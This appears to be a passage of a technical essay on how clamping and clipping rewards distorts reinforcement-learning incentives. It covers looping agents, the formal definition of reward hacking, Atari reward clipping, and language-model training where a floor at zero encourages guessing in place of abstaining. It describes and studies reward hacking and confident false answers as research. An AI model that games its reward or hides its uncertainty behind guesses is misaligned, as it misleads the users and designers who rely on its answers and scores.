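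Clamping the episode's total instead of each step removes the advantage of bunching. The first four rows of the table would all give 0, even though the fourth should score much lower. Violations that push the episode's total further below zero therefore still go unpenalized. If a robot is 50 points below zero with ten steps left and can earn at most 1 point on each, nothing it does can change its clamped total.

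### Loops of progress and retreat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of an agent earning the same reward repeatedly. The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, according to a passage that Klassen quotes, it received a reward for riding toward the goal but no punishment for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

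Suppose the bicycle agent's reward is proportional to the distance it gains towards a faraway goal, with no penalty for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, so the agent collects the reward for 60 metres of progress without ending up any nearer. Randløv and Alstrøm left out the penalty, but a designer who included it and then clamped the reward at zero would create the same incentive.

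Now suppose the simple robot gets +1 for a step toward a goal and −1 for a step away. The goal is five steps away and pays a further 10 on arrival. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

walking to the goal: (1 − 0.99⁵) / 0.01 + 0.99⁴ × 10 ≈ 14.5

back and forth, raw: 1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5

back and forth, clamped: 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.

Walking to the goal has no negative rewards, so the clamp leaves its return at 14.5. Going back and forth does have negative rewards, and setting them to zero raises its return by about 49.7, far more than the 14-point lead walking had without the clamp. In this example, going back and forth has a higher clamped return than walking to the goal whenever the discount factor is above about 0.96.

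Looping yields more reward than going straight to the goal because progress toward a goal is limited, while a robot can retreat and advance forever. A robot that has to walk at a steady speed can earn its full reward on every step, so turning back would only reduce its total. The incentive to loop is therefore a concern mainly for tasks with a destination or a finish, where it adds to the incentive to prolong the episode.

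According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), extra rewards given as hints should add up to zero around any cycle, ignoring discounting. A reward of +1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back passes this test. A clamp at zero fails it on any cycle that includes a negative raw reward, because the clamp raises that reward and never lowers another to compensate.

A clamp can bring back a loop that potential-based shaping had removed. In an example that Klassen uses, a bicycle gets −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step forward. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = +1, so the bicycle can gain unlimited reward by going back and forth. Klassen fixes this with potentials that rise by 3 from one position to the next. A step back now loses an extra 3, so the pair gives 2 − 4 = −2. If the designer then clamps each step's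 total reward at zero, the −4 becomes zero and the pair gives +2, twice as much as before Klassen's fix.

Similar cycles can arise when the agent is a language model. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on tasks such as household chores and online shopping. They list the requirements of each task and measure progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for each step is the change in progress, which can be negative. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final progress, so undoing work and redoing it earns nothing overall.

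In most of their runs, however, Chen and colleagues clip each change to between −0.3 and +0.3. They point out that the changes may no longer add up correctly, so they don't claim that their reward preserves the best policy. One of their examples shows how a cycle could become profitable. A task has four requirements, where the third depends on the first two and the fourth depends on the third. An agent that has met all four and then breaks the first loses credit for it and some of the credit for the third and fourth. With one choice of settings, its progress drops from 1 to about 0.38. If it corrects the mistake on one step and confirms the requirement on the next, its progress rises to 0.75 and then to 1. After clipping, the agent loses 0.3 for the drop and gains 0.55 for the recovery.

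| Step | Change in progress | Clipped to [−0.3, 0.3] | Clamped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the requirement | −0.62 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Corrects the mistake | +0.37 | +0.30 | +0.37 |
| Confirms the requirement | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | 0 | +0.25 | +0.62 |

The two-sided clip makes the cycle worth 0.25 because it shrinks one large loss more than it shrinks two smaller gains. A floor at zero makes it worth 0.62 because it removes the loss. Correcting and confirming in a single step would bring the clipped total back to zero, but the total under the floor would still be 0.62.

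Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that designers rarely use potential-based shaping in practice and usually build rewards by hand from what they know about the task. Without the protection of potential-based shaping, the penalty for retreating may be the only thing that makes a loop unprofitable.

### Do the raw and clamped rewards form a hackable pair?

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward it receives but does badly at what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally. Two rewards are hackable if some policy A has a strictly higher return than some policy B under one reward and a strictly lower return under the other.

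One example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic (1) to cleaning the other two rooms (0). The owner prefers the other two rooms (2) to the attic (1), so the rewards are hackable. If the robot's reward leaves out only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be safe, depending on what remains.

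To show that a raw reward and its clamped version are hackable, it is enough to find one reversal. The examples above provide several:

| Policies | Raw returns | Clamped returns | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure +1 or gamble | 1 and −1 | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Gentle or violent escape | 95.5 and 79.0 | 97.0 and 99.0 | Yes |
| Penalties of 4, spread or bunched | 0 and 0 | 0 and 3 | No, raw returns tie |
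| Squared torque, smooth or violent | 0 and −12 | 0 and 3 | Yes |
| Walk to the goal or loop | 14.5 and 0.5 | 14.5 and 50 | Yes |

Bunching penalties is a reversal when it increases the total harm, as it does with squared torque. Bunching a fixed total of penalties doesn't count, because the definition requires a strict preference on both sides.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another way to find a reversal: look for a small change in the policy that raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose the robot takes the gamble with probability q. Its raw return is 1 − 2q and its clamped return is 1 + q. Increasing q lowers the raw return and raises the clamped return, so a policy-gradient method that trains on clamped rewards will tend to increase q.

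Most clamps that have any effect reverse the ranking of at least two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same result holds when considering only policies that are already close to the best.

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies identically only if a designer can turn one into the other by positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. A clamp that changes some rewards rarely meets this condition.

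Clamping at zero has no effect if the raw reward is never negative. For example, the energy-saving reward of Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues stays between 0 and 1 on every step. If the raw reward is never positive, the clamped reward is always zero. The raw and clamped rewards are then technically an unhackable pair, because every policy earns the same clamped return, but the agent has nothing to learn from.

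Clamping is also safe when the reward can take only two values and all episodes have the same length. Clamping −1 and +1 to 0 and +1 is the same as adding 1 and dividing by 2, so policies keep their ranking. With a third value, the ranking can change. Suppose a robot makes a single choice among options worth 1, −0.1 and −5, which the clamp turns into 1, 0 and 0. No two options change places, but a coin flip between the best and the worst goes from being worse than the middle option (an average of −2 against −0.1) to being better (0.5 against 0).

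Whether the rewards are hackable can thus depend on whether the agent can randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite list of policies, every reward has another reward that ranks the policies differently, reverses no pair, and still ranks some policies above others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails for certain lists where the policies differ in only one respect. The corrected theorem still doesn't guarantee that the clamped reward is unhackable. PPO also chooses actions at random during training, so a list of deterministic policies would leave out most of the policies it goes through.

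The disagreement between raw and clamped rewards can also be measured by degree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a family of distances between rewards, called STARC metrics, that ignore differences with no effect on the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. If the sure +1 and the gamble are the robot's only options, the distance between the raw and clamped rewards is 1, because policies that gamble less often rank higher under the raw rewards and lower under the clamped ones. A clamp that changed only a few rewards slightly would usually give a distance near 0.

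A hackable pair of rewards also doesn't prove that an agent will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts reversals between policies that training would never reach. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it doesn't identify the better one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that hackability doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

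Under the raw reward, the robot that was learning to balance got a higher return by falling at once than by continuing. Clamping the reward made continuing more profitable, which in this case is what the designer wanted. Both rewards can be hacked. A designer also wrote the raw reward, and it can be wrong.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that does depend on the outcome. The substitute reward must be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy. The substitute is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

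If the raw reward is the true one and the reference policy gambles one time in ten, that policy averages 0.8 in raw reward, and the raw and clamped rewards have a correlation of about 0.69 over its outcomes (+1, +4 and −6). The policy that maximises the clamped reward always gambles and averages −1 in raw reward, so the clamp is hackable by this definition too. If the gamble's bad outcome were −1 instead of −6, always gambling would average 1.5 in raw reward and beat the reference policy, so the clamp would not be hackable.

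## What did reward clipping do to agents playing Atari games?

The previous section's examples were calculations, but truncated rewards have also changed how trained agents behave. The best-documented case comes from Atari video games, where clipping limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Unlike a floor at zero, this made large gains look like small ones and still penalised losses. Only part of the evidence therefore applies to a floor, namely that agents stop distinguishing between events whose rewards clipping has made equal.

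### Why DQN clipped its rewards

DQN (deep Q-network) learns Q-values for a game's actions from the pixels on the screen. Its designers wanted the same settings to work for every game, although scoring varies widely between games. Winning a rally in Pong earns 1 point, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600.

The first paper on DQN, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), covered seven games. During training, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This limited the size of the errors that DQN learned from, which made it easier to use the same learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the network) for all the games. The paper also noted that clipping might hurt the agent's performance, since the agent could no longer distinguish between rewards of different sizes. The better-known 2015 version, by Mnih and colleagues,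 clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers. It also clipped the prediction errors to that range.

Large targets disturb any critic, but differences in reward scale between games cause a further problem. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that the updates to a network's lower layers grow with the square of the targets. If one game's rewards are 100 times larger than another's, the errors are about 100 times larger, and so are the last layer's weights once it has adapted. The lower layers' updates depend on the product of these errors and weights, so they are about 10,000 times larger. A learning rate that suits one game is therefore far too high or too low for the other.

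Clipping soon became routine, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) lists it among the standard settings for Atari experiments. Because most nonzero rewards in these games are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to maximise how often it scores rather than how many points it earns. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) calls this an aliasing effect because rewards of 1 and 1,000 look identical to the agent, even if they come from very different situations.

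### Removing the clip from 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested three versions of Double DQN, an improvement on DQN, on 57 Atari games. One clipped rewards and errors as usual, one clipped neither, and one replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art.

Pop-Art keeps a running average μ of the critic's targets and a running measure σ of their spread. The network learns to predict the normalised target (Y − μ) / σ instead of the raw target Y, and the algorithm converts its output back by multiplying by σ and adding μ. Changing μ and σ would normally change every prediction at once, so Pop-Art adjusts the last layer's weights w and constant b to compensate:

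w_new = (σ / σ_new) · w

b_new = (σ·b + μ − μ_new) / σ_new.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and the network outputs 5 for some state. A run of large targets then raises μ to 2 and σ to 10. The adjustment changes the output to 0.3, so the prediction stays at 10 × 0.3 + 2 = 5. Without the adjustment, the output would still be 5 and the prediction would jump to 10 × 5 + 2 = 52.

Pop-Art updates μ and σ before it updates the network, so an extreme target has already increased σ by the time the network learns from it. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size, however large the raw target is. This limits the damage from a sudden large penalty, as a clamp would, but without ever giving two different targets the same value.

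In a small non-game test, a network had to output whole numbers up to 1,023, except that every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Ordinary training needed a learning rate about a tenth of Pop-Art's to stay stable on the large targets, so it barely improved between them. Normalising without adjusting the last layer allowed the higher learning rate, but each large target made the predictions for the small ones worse.

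Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size in each Atari game. With the most extreme 5% of games excluded, the sizes ranged over more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art (from about 1 to 20). The range probably stayed wide with clipping because games also differ in how often they give rewards.

The paper doesn't give game scores for the version with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, so it doesn't show how much clipping improved play. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, including a tie at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. When scores were adjusted for how well humans and random players do, Pop-Art's median advantage over clipping was 0.4% and its mean advantage was 34%.

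The mean of +34% is hard to interpret because it probably comes from a different formula than the one stated in the paper. The stated formula divides each agent's lead over random play by the gap between human and random play. In Video Pinball, that gap is only 1,411 points, so Pop-Art's lower score would count as a drop of about 18,000 percentage points and pull the mean far below zero. The median and the number of games are more reliable, and by those measures the two methods are about equally good overall.

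Individual games changed much more, as these raw scores show:

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

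Pong is a useful check because its rewards never fall outside −1 to 1, so clipping changes nothing. The two agents scored almost the same on it. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent did worse than random play, which looks more like a failure to learn than a different strategy. The scores therefore reflect both what the agents were trained to maximise and how well they learned. The scores for the agent with clipped rewards come from an earlier paper. Each method has only one score per game, so small differences could be due to chance.

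### Ghosts, pellets and motherships

Clipping changed an agent's goals most clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but clipping makes both worth 1. If chasing a 1,600-point ghost means missing five pellets, the chase brings a net gain of 1,475 points under the raw reward but a net loss of 4 under the clipped one. The clipped agent was indifferent between ghosts and pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. The Pop-Art agent's score was 70% of the way from random to human play, compared with 36% for the clipped agent.

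A floor at zero would not have caused this problem, because the score in Ms. Pac-Man never goes down.

Clipping helped in Time Pilot. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run.

Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to its discount factor of 0.99. At about 15 decisions per second, a reward 12 seconds away counts for only 16% of its value. The agent therefore gave little weight to the next level, which made the mothership attractive. Clipping reduced the immediate reward and happened to offset the effect of this discounting. A clipped reward can thus produce a better score than the true one if it compensates for another flaw in the training, but the two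 errors won't necessarily cancel.

### Small penalties and rare treasures in Pitfall

Clipping has a different effect in games that combine small penalties with large rewards. Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms and worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points each, while many ordinary actions lose points, sometimes only 1. Reinforcement learning agents usually learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

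In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) solved the game in two phases. The first phase stores promising game states, returns to them and explores further from there, until it has recorded high-scoring runs. The second phase uses PPO to train a policy that can match those runs when the game is less predictable. Training starts near the end of a recorded run and moves to earlier starting points as the policy improves.

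Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that clipping made the second phase "nearly impossible" because it greatly exaggerated the common penalties relative to the rare treasures. They multiplied the rewards by 0.001 instead, so a treasure was worth 2 to 5 and a one-point penalty became -0.001. The final policies averaged 59,494 points. Earlier algorithms had scored above zero only with human demonstrations or in a fully predictable version of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues don't give scores for the clipped runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

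Restoring the true size of the rewards doesn't teach an agent to collect treasure if it never finds any. In the experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, the clipped agent scored −29.9 on Pitfall and the Pop-Art agent scored −2.6, while a human scored 6,464. Pop-Art may only have helped the agent avoid losses more reliably. Go-Explore, by contrast, trained its policies from recorded runs that had already reached the treasures.

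A floor at zero would make the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent can stand still or take one of two routes to a treasure worth 2,000. Each route includes 100 steps with a penalty, but the penalties are 1 point each on the first route and 30 points each on the second. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Choice | Raw | Clipped to [−1, 1] | Multiplied by 0.001 | Floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
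| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route with penalties of 1 | 1,900 | −99 | 1.9 | 2,000 |
| Route with penalties of 30 | −1,000 | −99 | −1 | 2,000 |

The agent should take the first route and refuse the second. Clipping makes both routes worse than standing still, so the agent gives up a large gain to avoid trivial losses. The floor makes both routes equally good and better than standing still, so the agent accepts a net loss of 1,000 points. Multiplying the rewards by 0.001 keeps the choices in the right order.

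Clamping rewards at zero would remove the agent's incentive to stand still in Pitfall, but the agent would still have to reach its first treasure by luck.

The penalties also interfered with another part of Go-Explore's training code. To save time, the code ended an attempt if its score was lower than the recorded run's score from 50 steps earlier. Suppose the recorded run lost 1 point on step 20. An attempt that copied it exactly would have a score of −1 on step 50, but the recorded run's score on step 0 was 0, so the code would end the attempt. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed this by allowing attempts to fall up to 250 points behind.

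### Shrinking penalties without removing them

A designer can also weaken penalties without setting them to zero. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained agents on DMLab-30, a collection of 30 three-dimensional tasks that includes mazes, laser tag and following written instructions. They transformed each reward r with a function they call "optimistic asymmetric clipping":

0.3 · min(tanh(r), 0) + 5 · max(tanh(r), 0).

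The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so gains can reach almost 5 but losses never exceed 0.3.

| Raw reward | Clipped to [−1, 1] | Asymmetric clipping | Floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1 | 5.00 | 10 |
| +1 | 1 | 3.81 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.23 | 0 |
| −10 | −1 | −0.30 | 0 |

With this function, an agent choosing between two routes to the same reward still prefers the one with fewer penalties, a preference that a floor can remove. But the function makes large penalties almost equal, since a loss of 10 counts only about 30% more than a loss of 1.

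Losses also no longer cancel gains of the same size. The earlier robot gets +1 for a step toward a goal and −1 for a step back. After the transformation, these two rewards add up to +3.58, which is 94% of the transformed reward for the forward step alone. The robot would therefore collect reward by going back and forth, almost as it does with a floor.

One result from Espeholt and colleagues fits the idea that weak penalties encourage careless behaviour. On a task in which agents carry out random written instructions, random play scored −5.9 and an agent trained only on that task scored −49.9. If training penalises mistakes lightly and rewards successes heavily, an agent does well to keep guessing, even if its mistakes add up to a large raw loss. But an agent trained on all 30 tasks with the same clipping function scored 66.8, so the function can't be the whole explanation. The researchers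 used it as a fixed setting, and none of their experiments isolates its effect. They used ordinary clipping from −1 to 1 in a separate group of single-task experiments.

### How newer agents handle large rewards

Some newer agents make large rewards easier to predict without changing what the agent tries to maximise. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, which *Nature* published in 2025. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, including the rewards, and trains its policy on sequences that the model imagines. One of its tools is the function

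symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1),

which compresses large positive and negative numbers equally. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 become 0.69 and 6.91, and penalties of the same sizes become −0.69 and −6.91. An inverse function, symexp, restores the original numbers.

A network can learn to predict the symlog of a reward or return, and the algorithm can then convert the prediction back. But the converted prediction is the wrong average when outcomes vary. The earlier robot that attempts a stair has a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of −20, so its true average reward is −1.1. A network that minimises the squared error after symlog would learn 0.9 × 0.69 − 0.1 × 3.04 ≈ 0.32, which converts back to about +0.38. This makes the stair look worth attempting when it isn't, though the error is smaller than with a floor at zero, which gives 0.9.

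DreamerV3 avoids this problem for rewards and returns by predicting probabilities. Its network spreads probability over a fixed list of values, called bins, which are close together near zero and far apart for large numbers. If neighbouring bins stand for 100 and 200, a target of 130 is represented as a 70% probability on 100 and 30% on 200. The algorithm predicts the average of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities, which can give the correct −1.1 for the stair. The size of each update depends on the probabilities, not the bins' values, so a penalty of 10,000 doesn't produce a larger update than a penalty of 10 just because the number is larger.

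DreamerV3 also divides each advantage by max(1, S), where S is a running estimate of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. If S is 400, an advantage of −40 becomes −0.1. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme returns from shrinking all the updates, though those returns still affect learning. The minimum of 1 keeps the algorithm from magnifying noise when rewards are rare. Positive and negative advantages are divided by the same number, so the scaling doesn't erase penalties.

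DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including 57 Atari games, and outperformed specialised algorithms. The agent relies heavily on its learned model of the environment, so this result doesn't prove that its treatment of rewards is better than clipping. Hafner and colleagues tested its techniques more directly by removing one at a time on 14 tasks. Removing either the division by S or the bins reduced average performance, although each technique mattered only on some tasks. They did not test clipping as a replacement.

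Other researchers have applied these techniques to simpler algorithms. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) adds symlog to PPO's critic, with or without the bins. The version without bins has the averaging problem described above. Neither version changes the rewards, so a loss of 20 still enters the advantage as −20.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) also tests reward scale directly, by multiplying all the rewards in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, by a constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged, so any drop in performance comes from the learning algorithm. A scale counts as usable if the agent keeps at least 80% of the reward rate it had without the multiplier. Pop-Art is among the methods compared.

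Clipping is still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and +1 but reports their performance in raw game points, so a strategy that scores often but earns few points would get a low score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that clipping can produce policies that make sense under the clipped reward but are poor under the true one, and describes Pop-Art as a way to avoid this.

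## What happens to penalties on language models when the score stops at zero?

An Atari agent receives many rewards in one game, so an action can still reduce its later rewards even if a floor removes the immediate penalty. A language model often gets a single score for a whole answer. Once that score drops to zero, a floor cancels every further penalty, and there are no later rewards for the answer to reduce.

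Suppose a designer gives a model 1 point for solving a problem and subtracts 0.2 for a messy layout and 0.3 for excessive length. A correct answer with both faults scores 0.5. A wrong answer with both faults has a raw score of −0.5, which the clamp raises to zero, so it scores the same as a short, tidy wrong answer. The penalties still apply to correct answers, so their effect depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, a messy layout lowers its average clamped score by 0.18, almost the full penalty. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, the average loss is only 0.01.

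A grader that only marks answers right or wrong creates the same incentives as a clamped score. A designer can fix a clamped score by removing the clamp, which restores the penalties already written, but the right-or-wrong grader has no penalties to restore.

### Guessing when unsure

Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for saying that it doesn't know, and −1 for a wrong answer. If it has a probability p of being right, the average score from guessing is

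raw: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

clamped: p.

With raw scores, guessing beats abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, but with clamped scores it does so at any probability above zero. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly. The expected score of that guess is −0.99 before clamping and +0.003 after.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that such guesses persist partly because most tests of language models reward them. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining never scores higher than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined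 grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for an abstention, but may give less than it would for an answer that contains false statements.

These benchmarks never had negative scores, so no one clamped them. They are also tests rather than training rewards, although a developer who trains a model to do well on them gives it the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text will make some false statements, particularly about facts with no pattern behind them, so scoring doesn't explain where false statements first come from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Scoring helps explain why later training doesn't teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

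"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. Guessing then has a positive average score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Clamping the score at zero removes all these penalties. A model that followed an instruction to answer only when 90% sure would then score lower than one that ignored it and always guessed.

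A scoring rule can discourage guessing without using negative numbers, as long as a wrong answer scores less than an abstention. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A floor at zero has no effect on this rule because none of its scores are negative.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters by using GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions. A three-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A two-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions.

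Under GRPO, the two-valued reward is equivalent to the three-valued reward clamped at zero. Clamping the three-valued reward gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for abstentions and wrong answers. Doubling those values and subtracting 1 gives the two-valued reward, which is 1 for correct answers and −1 for the other two. GRPO standardises the scores in each group, so neither the doubling nor the subtraction changes its advantages. The experiment therefore shows what a floor at zero would have done to the three-valued reward, although neither reward was actually clamped.

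The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. The abstention rates are 100% minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
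| Llama, without documents | Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Two-valued | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen, without documents | Before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
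| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the two-valued reward, both models almost stopped abstaining. Without documents, they gave more wrong answers than before training. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers to between 13% and 21%, but it also reduced correct answers by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with the two-valued reward. The models lost one correct answer for every three to eight wrong answers they avoided. The three-valued reward is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but a designer who cares only about correct answers would prefer the two-valued reward.

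GRPO's arithmetic explains why abstentions disappeared. Suppose a group of n answers contains c correct ones and w wrong ones, and the rest are abstentions. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an abstention has an advantage of

three-valued reward: (w − c) / n

clamped: −c / n.

The three-valued reward encourages abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so it applies the 50% rule without requiring the model to state its confidence. With clamped rewards, an abstention can never have a positive advantage. In a group of eight with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, an abstention's advantage is +0.5 with the three-valued reward and −0.125 with the clamped one. Wrong answers also have an advantage of −0.125 under the clamp, but the model has to attempt an answer to have any chance of being right.

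The difference was largest on questions that almost no version of the model could answer. The Llama model trained with the two-valued reward answered nearly all of these questions wrong, while the one trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping wrong answers at −1. With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. As expected, on the benchmark it trained for, the Llama model abstained more often as the reward rose (15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions) and gave fewer wrong answers (26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%). Even with the −0.5 reward, it gave fewer wrong answers than the model trained with the two-valued reward (39.5%), because a wrong answer still scored lower than an abstention.

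Another way to make up for a missing penalty is to reward abstentions on questions the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues put a question in this group if none of 256 sampled answers was right. Adding the abstention reward to the two-valued reward lowered the share of wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%, still about twice as high as with the simple three-valued reward. They suggest that the grouping goes out of date as the model learns.

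### Answers in the wrong format

A grading program usually needs the final answer in a fixed format. In *DCPO*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward of +1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for any answer in the wrong format. A floor at zero would give any answer in the wrong format the same score as a wrong answer in the right format.

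Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem and none is correct, but four are in the right format. Those four have a raw score of 0 and the other twelve have −1, so the average is −0.75 and the advantages before scaling are +0.75 and −0.25. The model can therefore learn the format before it has solved any problem. With clamped scores, all 16 answers tie at zero, and the model learns nothing from the group under ordinary GRPO.

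If one of the four well-formatted answers is correct, the clamped update discourages the other three as much as it discourages the twelve in the wrong format. The model can still learn the format from its correct answers, but it has fewer examples.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, more than 90% of answers had a nonzero advantage during the first few steps of training, which they attribute largely to the negative scores for bad formatting. Once the models had learned the format, the share fell below 50% with GRPO. A floor at zero would have removed many of the early differences in score. The harm might be brief for a model that often finds correct answers, since the formats in these experiments were easy to learn. It would probably last longer on problems where the first correct answer takes a long time to appear.

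### Penalties for length

Suppose a designer wants shorter reasoning and subtracts 0.0002 for every token, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model uses n tokens and has a probability p of being right, its average score is

raw: p − 0.0002 × n

clamped: p × (1 − 0.0002 × n), for answers up to 5,000 tokens.

An extra token lowers the raw score by 0.0002 whether or not the answer is right. Clamping removes this penalty from wrong answers, so an extra token lowers the clamped score by an average of 0.0002 × p, where p is the fraction of problems the model solves. When the model solves only 1% of problems, clamping makes the average length penalty 100 times smaller.

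Clamping the score at zero changes how long the model should think about hard problems. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises its chance of success from 1% to 2%, its average raw score falls from −0.19 to −0.38, but its average clamped score rises from 0.008 to 0.012. On a problem it has no chance of solving, it could use all 5,000 tokens without lowering its clamped score.

Weakening the length penalty on hard problems can also be useful. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving a problem if it reasons for 3,000 tokens. Without the clamp, the attempt has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the model does better to write a one-line wrong answer, which scores just below 0. This is another case of termination bias, because the model ends its answer early for the same reason that a robot falls over. With the clamp, the attempt has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which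 is better than the one-line answer's score of 0.

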